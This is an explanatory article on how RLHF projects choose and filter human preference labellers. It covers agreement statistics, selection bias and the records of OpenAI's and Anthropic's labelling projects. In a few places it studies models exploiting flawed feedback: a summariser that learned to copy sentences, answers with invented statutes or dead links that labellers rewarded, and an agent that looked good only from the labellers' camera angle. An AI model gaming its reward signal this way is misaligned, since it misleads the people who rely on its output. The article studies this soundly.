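# Choosing human labellers for preference data, and whether the selection criteria predict good judgement

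## Preference labels and the measurement of agreement

Language models learn to write by predicting text, and a model with no other training makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore pay people to compare the model's answers, record which answer each person judged better, and train the model towards the kind of answer those people chose. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who make the comparisons are labellers, also called annotators or raters, or crowdworkers when they are hired for small tasks through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk).

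Developers want labellers with good judgement because the labellers' choices are the training signal. Few developers have measured judgement directly. Most have instead selected people by how well they write, their record on a platform, an entrance test or a degree, or how often they agree with the project's researchers or with their own earlier answers. Each of these is a proxy criterion, an easily checked trait that stands in for judgement. Most of the evidence on whether these criteria identify better judges comes as agreement figures, which are easy to misread.

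### From two answers to a trained model

Suppose a user writes that a landlord has kept a deposit and asks what to do. The model produces two answers. The short one suggests asking the landlord in writing for an itemised list of deductions and looking up the local deadline. The other runs to five paragraphs, cites a section of a housing act that does not exist, and promises that the tenant will win. A labeller reads both and clicks on the long one. The developer keeps a preference label but not the labeller's reason. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) represents such a label as a prompt *x*, two responses *y*₁ and *y*₂, and a value *z* that is 1 if the first response is better and 0 if the second is.

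Some projects also ask labellers how strong their preference is. Bai, Jones and colleagues asked this when they trained an assistant at Anthropic, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), but they used the answers only to drop the weakest preferences and weighted all the remaining comparisons equally.

The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number *r*. (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model.) The fit assumes that the chance of a labeller preferring answer A to answer B depends on the gap between their scores:

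P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a labeller prefers one to the other. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73% and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the model as a special case of the most widely used family of models of human choice. Training the reward model adjusts its scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. In the last stage, the developer trains the language model by reinforcement learning, in which it produces many answers and shifts towards those that the reward model scores highly.

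If one labeller picks the invented statute once, the effect disappears among thousands of other labels. If most labellers do so most of the time, length and legal-looking detail raise the score, and the finished model writes longer answers with more legal-looking detail. Some evidence supports this worry. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying is not helpful and that they should reward only honest responses, but the workers still often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an experiment outside language in which a simulated agent learned a behaviour that looked good only from its labellers' camera angle. The common labelling errors listed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) include preferring long answers and preferring fluent wrong ones.

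Kaufmann and colleagues describe an extension of the formula above that multiplies the score gap by a coefficient β, which is large for a precise labeller and near zero for one who picks at random. The ordinary version fixes β at 1 for everyone, so a careless label affects the scores as much as a careful one. Estimating β requires a calibration task with known true scores, which preference data seldom include. Much of the quality control therefore depends on which labellers are chosen.

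### Judging helpfulness and harmlessness

Bai and colleagues gave crowdworkers two tasks. In the helpfulness task, workers sent the model any text-based request they liked, such as a question, a document to edit or a plan to discuss, and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model, for example into helping with a bank robbery or using toxic language, and chose the more *harmful* response. The researchers deliberately left helpfulness and harmlessness largely undefined and let the workers interpret them.

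Judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness usually have no single correct answer. Whether five paragraphs help more than two lines depends on what the asker wanted, and one user may welcome detail that another finds tiresome. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that a cautious tone suits a safety-critical subject but irritates in casual conversation. Harm is a matter of degree. The two qualities also conflict: Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. A careful labeller who judged one quality when the developer wanted the other could therefore be wrong on most items. Some parts of an answer can be checked, such as whether a statute exists, but Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking.

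Labelling projects almost inevitably lack a complete answer key. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with experience of labelling projects. They observe that nobody would need labellers if the true label were available for every item. Projects work around this with gold labels, which are answers that researchers or experts fix in advance for a subset of items and use to test the other labellers. These are still human judgements, and two of the interviewees added that a gold set that does not represent the wider material will systematically miss problems in it. What should count as gold also depends on the labeller's role, since one project may want people to apply its rules, another may want expert knowledge, and a third may want the tastes of the public.

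### Agreement and chance

Preference labels have no answer key, so projects compare labellers with one another. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. Researcher agreement is raw agreement between a labeller and a researcher on the project. Most major RLHF papers report no agreement statistics in their methodology sections, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026).

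Two people who answer at random will still agree some of the time, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two raters answered at random, each keeping their own rate of each answer. For a yes-or-no question on which they say yes at rates *a* and *b*, pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when agreement is at chance level, and negative when it is below chance.

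In *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of news articles, two annotators marked wording that can trigger cognitive biases. Over 50 articles, one annotator found negativity bias in 24 and the other in 11, which are rates of 0.48 and 0.22. Chance agreement is therefore pₑ = 0.48 × 0.22 + 0.52 × 0.78 = 0.51. The reported kappa is 0.47, which is possible with these rates only if the first annotator also marked all 11 of the second's articles. The two then agree on 37 of the 50 articles, or 74%, and (0.74 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.47. In all 13 disagreements, the first annotator found the bias and the second did not. *BAIT* also attributes the disagreement to different thresholds rather than scattered judgements. A middling kappa can thus come from two annotators who are each consistent but apply different thresholds.

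Preference labels are simpler in this respect, because the labeller has to choose one of two answers and the developer can show them in random order. The better answer then comes first half the time, and a labeller who goes by content picks each position about equally often. With *a* and *b* both at one half, pₑ = ¼ + ¼ = ½, and for raw agreement A the formula shrinks to

κ = 2A − 1

If the developer shuffles the order of the answers separately for each labeller, even two labellers who always click on the first one will choose the same answer only half the time.

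Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between their researchers and their crowdworkers, a kappa of 0.26. For a 2020 OpenAI project on summaries, Kaufmann and colleagues report 73% agreement (plus or minus 4 points) among researchers and 77% (plus or minus 2) between researchers and labellers, or kappas of 0.46 and 0.54. Going from 63% to 77% therefore doubles the agreement beyond chance. Agreement rates also depend on the number of options. In an earlier project, people compared four answers at a time, where guessing gives 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with labellers 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Sixty per cent agreement on a four-way choice gives a kappa of (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47, practically the same as for 73% agreement on pairs.

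Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ the disagreement that chance would produce. It adds several things that Cohen's kappa lacks. It takes any number of labellers, it copes with gaps where some people skipped some items, it adjusts for small samples, and on a graded scale it can count a 3 against a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 4. Social scientists commonly rely on data at 0.8 or above and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8.

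In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators who graded answers from 0 to 4 reached an alpha of 0.571, well short of that convention. The average grade of a whole panel did better, at 0.802 on a related coefficient, since individual slips partly cancel. When the same annotators picked a winner, pairs of them agreed in 72.1% of cases, and Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two people, was 0.421. (A chance level of exactly one half would give 0.44. Fleiss' kappa estimates chance from the picks people actually made, which presumably accounts for the gap.)

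The annotators also answered yes or no to whether a response was complete, and they said yes only 11.8% of the time. Two people who each said yes at random at that rate would agree on 79% of items. The kappa was 0.411, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 88%. So 72% agreement on picks and 88% agreement on this yes-or-no question give nearly the same kappa. Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that depends less on how rare an answer is, was 0.846 on the same answers. Anyone comparing agreement across projects needs to know the question format, the frequency of each answer and the coefficient used. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published agreement metrics, many of them mathematically equivalent, and note that there is no settled threshold for a good score.

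### What agreement implies about accuracy

Agreement and accuracy do have an exact relation under strong assumptions. Suppose every pair of answers has a better one. Labeller 1 picks it with probability *p* and labeller 2 with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 4pq − 2p − 2q + 1, which factorises:

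2A − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

For two-way choices, kappa is the product of the two labellers' skill above guessing, on a scale where a coin-flipper scores 0 and someone who never errs scores 1. Two labellers who are each right 80% of the time both score 0.6, so kappa is 0.36 and they agree on 68% of items.

Running the relation backwards from a published figure takes a further assumption about how the two labellers compare.

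| Raw agreement | Kappa | Accuracy of each, if both are equally good | Accuracy of one, if the other never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.26 | 75% | 63% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 84% | 73% |
| 77% | 0.54 | 87% | 77% |

An agreement rate of 63% between researchers and crowdworkers doesn't by itself show whether the researchers were always right and the crowdworkers were rather poor judges, or whether both groups were moderately good judges who made different mistakes.

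The formula's weakest assumption is that the labellers' errors are independent. This fails, for example, when items differ in difficulty. If half the pairs are so easy that both labellers are always right, and the other half so hard that both guess, each labeller's accuracy is 75% and they agree on 75% of items. The formula with p = q = 0.75 predicts only 62.5% agreement, and using it to estimate accuracy from the observed 75% agreement would give 85% for each labeller.

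A bias that labellers share can raise their agreement while lowering their accuracy. The two labellers in the earlier example are each right 80% of the time and agree on 68% of pairs. If the worse answer is much longer in a quarter of the pairs, and both labellers always choose it there but judge the rest as before, their agreement rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 76%, while their accuracy falls to 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%. Applied to 76% agreement, the formula would give an accuracy of 86% for each labeller. Kappa corrects for agreement expected from guessing but not for errors the labellers share. In this example the longer answer comes first half the time, so chance agreement stays at one half and kappa rises from 0.36 to 0.52.

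Low agreement can mislead in the opposite direction, when no answer is better for everybody. Cai and Li let *p* stand for the share of the whole population that would prefer the first answer, and give each labeller an attentiveness η between 0 and 1:

P(label = first answer) = ½ + η(p − ½)

A labeller with η = 0 picks either option with equal probability, and one with η = 1 picks each option as often as the population does. If two such labellers choose independently, the factorisation above gives 2A − 1 = η₁η₂(2p − 1)². Two perfectly attentive labellers (η₁ = η₂ = 1) therefore agree 52% of the time on a question that divides people 60 to 40.

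Cai and Li also point out that the labels alone cannot separate a labeller's care from the difficulty of the question. A fully attentive labeller (η = 1) on questions with a 60% preference for the first answer and a mostly careless one (η = 0.2) on questions with a 100% preference for it both choose the first answer 60% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires outside information. Cai and Li are interested in ordinary ChatGPT users, who sometimes see two responses and click on the one they like, with nobody checking. They therefore take the two responses from models of different strength and assume that the stronger model's overall win rate is known.

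### Reliability, validity and proxies

Harvey and colleagues take two terms from measurement theory in the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if the same person or someone else can repeat it and get the same result, and valid if it captures what the researcher wanted it to capture. A scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. Agreement between labellers is evidence of reliability, but Harvey and colleagues call it a mistake to treat it as evidence of validity, because labellers can misread a concept in the same way or share a flawed assumption. They add that agreement is not necessarily meaningful at all for tasks based on preference. Several of their interviewees knew that high agreement does not imply correct labels but pursued it anyway because outsiders expect to see it.

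Another form of reliability is whether one person gives the same answer when labelling the same item twice. Researchers rarely check this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported doing so. Checking it can help separate disagreements of taste from random slips, since only disagreements of taste should persist when a labeller sees the item again.

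The source of a disagreement also matters when choosing labellers. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources. A labeller may fail to follow the instructions (error), or the instructions may leave the answer open (ambiguity). The item may lack the information needed to settle the answer (impossibility). The answer may depend on the labeller's values (subjectivity), or the labeller may be the wrong sort of respondent, such as an AI system in a study of human preferences (identity). Their remedies for error and identity include filtering labellers. They recommend better instructions for ambiguity and subjectivity, and better data for impossibility. If a project with vague instructions drops everyone who disagrees, it will be left with people who happen to interpret the instructions the same way.

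A direct measure of someone's judgement would be their accuracy on items with a trustworthy answer. Proxy criteria are cheaper but less direct. Writing ability is one example, since Anthropic conjectured in 2022 that crowdworkers who write well also judge well. Agreement with researchers is also a proxy unless one accepts the researchers' labels as the standard.

### What a test of a proxy needs

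Universities have spent longer studying a similar problem, which is whether an entrance exam picks good students. They look for predictive validity, the correlation between test scores and a later outcome. To estimate it, a labelling project needs a score on the proxy for every candidate, including those who would normally fail.

A test of selection criteria needs an outcome that does not come from the proxy used to select labellers. If a project admits people for agreeing with its researchers and then reports that they agree with its researchers, it has shown that the trait persists, but not that the researchers were right. The outcome must also be measured precisely enough to distinguish between labellers. If a labeller is right 75% of the time and judges only 50 gold items, their measured accuracy has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which can obscure the differences between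 candidates.

The last requirement, that candidates vary on both the proxy and the outcome, is the easiest to break, because a developer usually has outcomes only for the people it let in. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, show the effect on 1,000 artificial applicants, each with an entrance-test score, a school grade and a measure of later success. The researchers generated the data so that the test would correlate strongly with success (0.57 in the sample they drew) and the grade weakly, with test and grade unrelated to each other. When they admitted the 20% with the highest sum of test and grade, the correlation between test and success fell to 0.37 among those admitted.

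Part of the drop comes from range restriction. The admitted group has a higher average score and a narrower spread, so differences in test scores explain less of the differences in outcome. Zimmermann and colleagues quote the psychologist Cyril Burt, who more than half a century earlier had called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it ranks those it admitted. With only 20 admitted labellers, a correlation of 0.37 would be hard to tell from zero. Some narrowing happens before anyone applies a test, because applicants select themselves from a wider population. *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests* notes this of medical students, and it must also be true of people who sign up to a labelling platform.

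The rest of the drop comes from combining criteria. Applicants with a low test score get in only if they have a high grade, and vice versa, so the two were strongly negatively correlated among those admitted (−0.71) although they were unrelated among all applicants. Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022), in *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*, illustrate this with basketball. Among 540 players in the 2018 season of the NBA, the top American league, height did not predict points scored or overall contribution. A narrow range of heights was not the cause, since players ran from 5 feet 9 to 7 feet 3. Short players reach the league only if they are exceptional in other ways.

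Huber and colleagues simulated selection processes that weigh several criteria together. A useless test that counted towards admission correlated negatively with success among those admitted, and this could happen even when the process rejected only 5% of applicants. Finding no correlation among those admitted is therefore weak evidence against a criterion, and may even be evidence for it. A labelling project could make the same error if it weighs writing samples, degrees and test scores together and then compares only the people it hired.

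Statistical methods can correct for the effect of selection on the correlation. In simulations by Zimmermann and colleagues with a 20% admission rate, methods that allow for several criteria came within about 0.01 of the true correlation on average, while the simplest formula underestimated it by 0.10. These methods need the rejected candidates' scores on the selection measures, and they assume that the relation among admitted candidates continues in an orderly way below the cutoff. A more convincing design, which Zimmermann and colleagues describe from a study of learner drivers, lets people who failed the theory test take the practical test anyway. For labellers, that would mean giving the same gold items to some of the candidates rejected in screening.

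## OpenAI's summarisation labellers, 2019 to 2020

OpenAI ran two projects in which people compared summaries and a language model learned from their choices. In 2019, it bought labels from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and left most of the quality control to Scale. In 2020, it built its own labelling website and trained, monitored and sometimes dismissed the labellers itself. It also tried training the model without the less reliable labels, which directly tests whether filtering labellers by agreement helps.

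### Buying labels from Scale AI

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's language model GPT-2 on four tasks in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In two of them, the model continued a passage from a book in either a positive or a vividly descriptive way. In the other two, it summarised news articles or Reddit posts. For each item, a labeller saw four outputs and picked the best.

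OpenAI sent Scale written instructions and about 100 comparisons that its own researchers had labelled. Scale taught the task to a few trusted labellers, had them judge a large set of items, and kept the items on which several of them agreed. It mixed these benchmark items into its freelancers' ordinary work and filtered out freelancers who disagreed with the trusted labellers too often. Scale only sometimes checked quality against a small number of gold labels from OpenAI's researchers.

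Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement afterwards on two of the tasks. They took 100 items that five labellers had each answered, and two of the researchers labelled the same items.

| Chance that both pick the same output out of four | Positive continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
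| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

(The 38% and 46% quoted earlier as rates between researchers and labellers come from the body of the paper. The appendix, which breaks the figures down by pairing, gives those numbers for pairs of labellers, so the sentence in the body looks like a slip.)

Agreement between a researcher and a labeller, measured by kappa, was 0.25 on continuations and 0.17 on summaries, compared with 0.49 and 0.48 between two researchers. The labellers were much noisier than the researchers on both tasks, but on summaries, oddly, they agreed with each other more than they agreed with the researchers.

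On summaries, labellers agreed with researchers less often than noise alone would predict. If everyone aimed at the same answer and made independent mistakes that fell evenly on the three wrong options, the kappa between a labeller and a researcher would be the geometric mean of the kappas within the two groups. For continuations that is √(0.17 × 0.49) = 0.29, or 47% agreement, close to the observed 44%. For summaries it is √(0.28 × 0.48) = 0.37, or 52% agreement, but the observed figure was 38%. The labellers seem to have shared some idea of a good summary that the researchers did not hold.

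After training on 60,000 labels, the summarising model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96% of Reddit cases and 84% of news cases. They slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text, copied unchanged, to the model's summaries.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the labellers' preference for copied text. First, they instructed labellers to penalise inaccuracy and gave no instruction about copying, and copied sentences are usually true. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the copying model accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. This doesn't explain why labellers ranked copied text above good human summaries. Second, the researchers suggest that some labellers checked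 mainly for copying because it was quick. Scale's benchmark items would not catch this shortcut if the trusted labellers used it too.

Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to have Scale's labellers judge a model that Scale's labellers trained. A win in that test shows that the model has learned what the labellers reward, but not that they reward the right thing, and training pushes the model towards any quirk in how they work. The 96% preference over human summaries comes from a test of this kind. The researchers often checked models by labelling outputs themselves, but they were uneasy about publishing their own judgements of their models and made an exception only for the accuracy counts above.

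OpenAI collected labels while the model trained, so by the time Scale identified a worker who labelled poorly, some of that person's labels might already have gone into the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues thought data quality was probably the limiting factor and planned to collect labels in batches next time.

### Hiring and training labellers directly

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected labels in batches and took over managing the labellers. They define the task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". Agreement with the researchers was therefore the project's stated target, so they did not have to defend it as a proxy for something else.

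OpenAI's researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves, discussing disagreements with a few early labellers and writing instructions. They then recruited through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge. New labellers did paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and after some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement with the researchers' choices.

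Labellers earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they finished, which removes one reason to rush. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, because this brought out ambiguities that a reader who knows the post would miss. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's items came from a shared pool so that the researchers could compare labellers. Labellers had a shared chat room, and the researchers held office hours and sometimes video calls to go over disagreements. The researchers kept good labellers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

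Of the 21 labellers who answered an optional survey, 18 had a university degree, but Stiennon and colleagues report no agreement rates by education.

The agreement rates quoted earlier, 77 ± 2% between labellers and researchers and 73 ± 4% among researchers, come from comparisons between summaries by one baseline model. They don't show that the labellers were better than the researchers, because the margins are standard errors and the 4-point gap has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Over the whole training set, weighted by how much each person labelled, estimated agreement between labellers and researchers was lower, at 73 ± 3%.

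Agreement with researchers varied widely around these averages, from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons (between two varied outputs of a single trained model) to about 85% for the most proficient labellers on the easiest. The researchers' agreement with each other varied from about 65% to about 80% with difficulty alone. A labeller's score therefore depends a good deal on which comparisons they were given, and if a project ranks labellers on different comparisons, the ranking will partly reflect how hard those comparisons were.

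Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other, so most of their disagreements were not fixed differences of taste. Some probably arose because one researcher had missed a detail, and others because they initially weighed brevity and coverage differently. But their judgements were no longer independent after discussion, so the 95% agreement rate is weak evidence that they chose the better summary.

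Between the two projects, kappa between researchers and labellers on Reddit summaries rose from 0.17 to about 0.46. This rise can't be attributed to selection, because OpenAI changed the recruitment, pay, training, feedback, question format and summary-writing models all at once. OpenAI had also screened labellers for the same agreement that it reported. Screening for agreement is reasonable when the aim is to match the researchers' judgement, but Stiennon and colleagues say that researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard for more complex tasks on which people disagree.

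### Leaving out the weaker labels

Stiennon and colleagues tried two filters on the finished data. The first dropped labels below a confidence threshold. They set each labeller's threshold at the point on the nine-point scale above which they expected that person's labels to agree with the researchers 80% of the time. The second filter excluded workers with poorer agreement rates.

Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but the reward model was still better with them than without them. Leaving out the workers who agreed less "did not help". The researchers publish no figures for either test, so the size of the effects is unknown.

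Having fewer labels is one possible explanation, but the effect can't have been large. In the same project, doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. By that measure, losing a quarter of the labels would lower accuracy by about half a point. If removing the weaker workers did not make up even for that, the gain in label quality must have been small too.

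Cai and Li's attentiveness score η is 0 for a labeller who guesses. Inattentive labellers are wrong more often, but their errors fall equally on both sides, which weakens the signal without reversing it. When opinion is nearly even, the information in n labels grows roughly as n times the square of the labellers' average η.

Suppose half of 1,000 labels come from people with η = 0.7 and half from people with η = 0.3. Keeping all the labels gives 1,000 × 0.5² = 250, and dropping the weaker half gives 500 × 0.7² = 245, so the filter barely changes the amount of useful information. If the weaker half had been guessing (η = 0), keeping all the labels would give 1,000 × 0.35² = 122 and dropping the weaker half would still give 245, so the filter would double the useful information.

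This suggests that filtering helps when it removes people who add almost nothing. Stiennon and colleagues had already removed such people during paid training and by dismissals, which left a narrower range of fairly good labellers. Their null result therefore applies only to a second filter on top of the first, and isn't evidence that screening is pointless.

Two more reasons are plausible, though Stiennon and colleagues tested neither. Each labeller's agreement rate is noisy when researchers label only an occasional sample, so a cut-off will remove some good labellers and keep some bad ones. Labellers are also least confident on close pairs, so a confidence filter removes those pairs along with the errors and gives the reward model less training on fine distinctions.

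Averaging labels cancels out errors only when they are unrelated to the content of the answers. It doesn't cancel out a shared habit, such as the 2019 labellers' apparent preference for copied sentences. Filtering labellers by their agreement with others may even make this worse, because the people who lack the habit are the ones who disagree.

### Three votes on one comparison

Majority voting is another way to deal with weak labels, and *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes it as the standard way to combine several people's labels when training reward models. Where their data had enough repeated comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues took the most common of three labels, and agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

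The relation between accuracy and agreement predicts nearly the same rise. Labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, so if all of them are right with the same probability p, then (2p − 1)² = 2 × 0.72 − 1 = 0.44 and p is about 0.83. A single labeller also agreed with researchers 72% of the time, which puts the researchers at 0.83 too. A majority of three is right when at least two are right:

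p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.925

The majority should therefore agree with the researcher at a rate of 0.925 × 0.832 + 0.075 × 0.168 = 0.78.

So the prediction is 78%, and the paper found 77%. The calculation assumes that every pair has a better summary, that all pairs are equally hard, that labellers and researchers are equally accurate, and that their errors are unrelated. Under these assumptions, agreement could never pass 83% however many people voted, because the researcher would still be wrong 17% of the time. Difficulty certainly varied, given the range from 65% to 85%. At the other extreme, 44% of pairs could be obvious to everyone and the rest toss-ups. Two people would again agree 72% of the time, but a majority vote on a toss-up is still a toss-up, so the majority's agreement with the researcher would stay at 72%. The observed rise from 72% to 77% is evidence against this second case. It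 doesn't establish the first, because Stiennon and colleagues give no margin of error for either figure, and a bias shared by labellers and researchers would not show up at all.

The project usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons. The earlier arithmetic, which weights each label by the square of its skill above guessing, supports this choice. Three comparisons with one label each are worth 3 × 0.44 = 1.32, while one comparison decided by a vote of three labellers is worth 0.85² = 0.72. Repeated labels make more sense for test sets, where each answer needs to be right, or for finding out which labellers are reliable.

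### Evidence since 2020

Later experiments confirm that reward models can tolerate a lot of random error in their training labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained four kinds of reward model on them. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. As the noise grew, their predicted probabilities moved towards one half but mostly stayed on the correct side of it. Adding data brought modest gains on the same kind of material and sometimes lowered performance on a broader benchmark, where models trained on 10,000 examples from one dataset could outperform models trained on 140,000 from another.

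Accuracy may not be a sensitive enough measure, though. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the public dataset from Anthropic's crowdworkers. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the reward models' scores for the better and worse answers shrank much sooner, halving at 16% swapped labels for a small model and at 33% for a larger one. Wu then had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers. As the share of swapped labels rose, the picked answers improved less, as judged by the reward model trained on the original labels, and at 50% they were no better than random picks.

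Stiennon and colleagues report only how their filters affected reward model accuracy. A filter could have widened the gaps between scores and helped the final model without changing that accuracy, so their null result is weaker evidence than it first seems.

The damage from label errors also depends on which pairs they affect. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward models lost nearly all their signal, but flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that real disagreement concentrates on complex or ambiguous prompts, so random flipping probably understates the damage from human error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models trained on noisy labels held up well on safety questions but much less well on reasoning and difficult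 chat.

Cleaning preference data can help if the data are poor. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 automatic cleaning methods and trained a language model on each result. The most reliable method used six public reward models and removed any comparison whose label most of them rejected. It raised the trained model's average score, as measured by a separate reward model, from 6.00 to 7.29 on Anthropic's data and from 6.51 to 6.83 on HelpSteer2, a smaller dataset. Eight of the 13 methods raised the score on Anthropic's data, but only five did on HelpSteer2. This pattern fits the estimate in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are noisy, against under 4% in HelpSteer2's predecessor.

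The same contrast appears in *RLTHF* (2025), where flipping suspect labels raised a model's win rate against its starting version from 51.0% to 55.7% on Anthropic's data, but only from 59.4% to 60.2% on Reddit summaries. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) compares filtered data with random samples of the same size to control for volume. Filtering with reward models again helped a lot on some datasets and less on others.

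These studies filter comparisons, so they provide little direct evidence about filtering people. Yeh and Li examined 50 items that the committee had rejected and found that many had vague or empty prompts, such as a bare greeting, and some had correct labels. This is why removing suspect items generally worked better than flipping their labels. A project that dismissed labellers over such items would be penalising them for bad prompts. Yeh and Li also relied mostly on other models to judge the results, with a human check on 50 examples.

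Cai and Li come closer to the 2020 test. They estimate how attentive each user of a chatbot is, train only on the attentive users' labels, and report that this improves the trained model. Their users had not been screened, and some may well click at random. The arithmetic above favours dropping people who do that.

The alternative is to keep every labeller but give some less weight. In the 1,000-label example, weighting each person by attentiveness gives 500 × 0.7² + 500 × 0.3² = 290, better than either weighting all labels equally or dropping half. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use such an algorithm in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. It estimates the true preference for each pair from the labels, then measures how often each labeller matches those estimates. It uses the results to improve the estimates and repeats until they settle. Training then gives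 more weight to pairs on which reliable labellers agree, so a 3–2 vote counts for less than a 5–0 vote. Huang and colleagues report better results than standard methods on several benchmarks.

The algorithm has no answer key, so it rates labellers as reliable when they tend to agree with the weighted consensus. If OpenAI had applied it to the 2019 summaries, it could easily have given the highest reliability scores to the labellers who checked for copied sentences.

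## Anthropic's crowdworkers and the writing-skill conjecture, 2022

OpenAI chose its summary labellers by comparing their choices with its researchers'. When Anthropic trained a general assistant two years later, it looked at how its labellers wrote instead. Its crowdworkers talked to the model and judged its answers in the same sitting. Bai and colleagues conjectured that workers who wrote well and had more interesting discussions with the model would tend to have better judgement about which answers were helpful and harmless. They offer no study in support of this, and most of the evidence for and against it comes from their own paper.

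### Selecting workers by their conversations

The project recruited MTurk workers in the United States who held the platform's Masters qualification, which Amazon gives to people with a strong record. Bai and colleagues had also tried MTurk's general and international workers. Spot-checks suggested that these workers' data were considerably worse, but the researchers did no systematic comparison.

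Anthropic's researchers assessed only their most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and judged them mainly on the sophistication and variety of their dialogues. Those who did well became "select" workers, whom Anthropic kept for the rest of the project. The researchers also banned a few people whose data were very poor, and they vetted freelancers on Upwork in a similarly light way. The select group eventually had around 30 members, about half of them from Upwork. The researchers never filtered workers by agreement or by any other direct measure of label quality.

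The researchers judged workers by reading a few of their conversations partly because this was simpler and more intuitive than auditing labels. They also hoped that a large, varied dataset would be about as worthwhile as a smaller one with heavier checking. The paper's appendix adds that the usual quality control, which gives every worker the same gold items, did not fit the task. Each worker judged answers to their own messages, so no two people labelled the same thing.

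The researchers tried having workers review each other's conversations. Agreement between the reviewer and the worker who wrote the conversation was a poor guide to its quality, because more sophisticated conversations led to harder choices between answers. Workers who often raised difficult topics therefore tended to get lower agreement scores. Suppose two workers are equally good judges, right 80% of the time on easy comparisons and 65% on hard ones. If 20% of one worker's comparisons are hard and 80% of the other's are, their overall accuracy is 77% and 68%. Anthropic selected for sophisticated dialogue, so it probably favoured workers whose agreement scores understated how good their judgement was.

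Reading the dialogues also makes sense because the workers' messages became the prompts in the dataset, and someone who asks the same few trivia questions all day produces poor data however well they judge the answers. The selection rule could therefore have improved the dataset even if the conjecture were false. Workers' writing sometimes determined the label too. Late in the project, Upwork workers could edit one of the model's answers, and Anthropic then recorded the edited version as better than the original. This affected less than 10% of the final batch of data.

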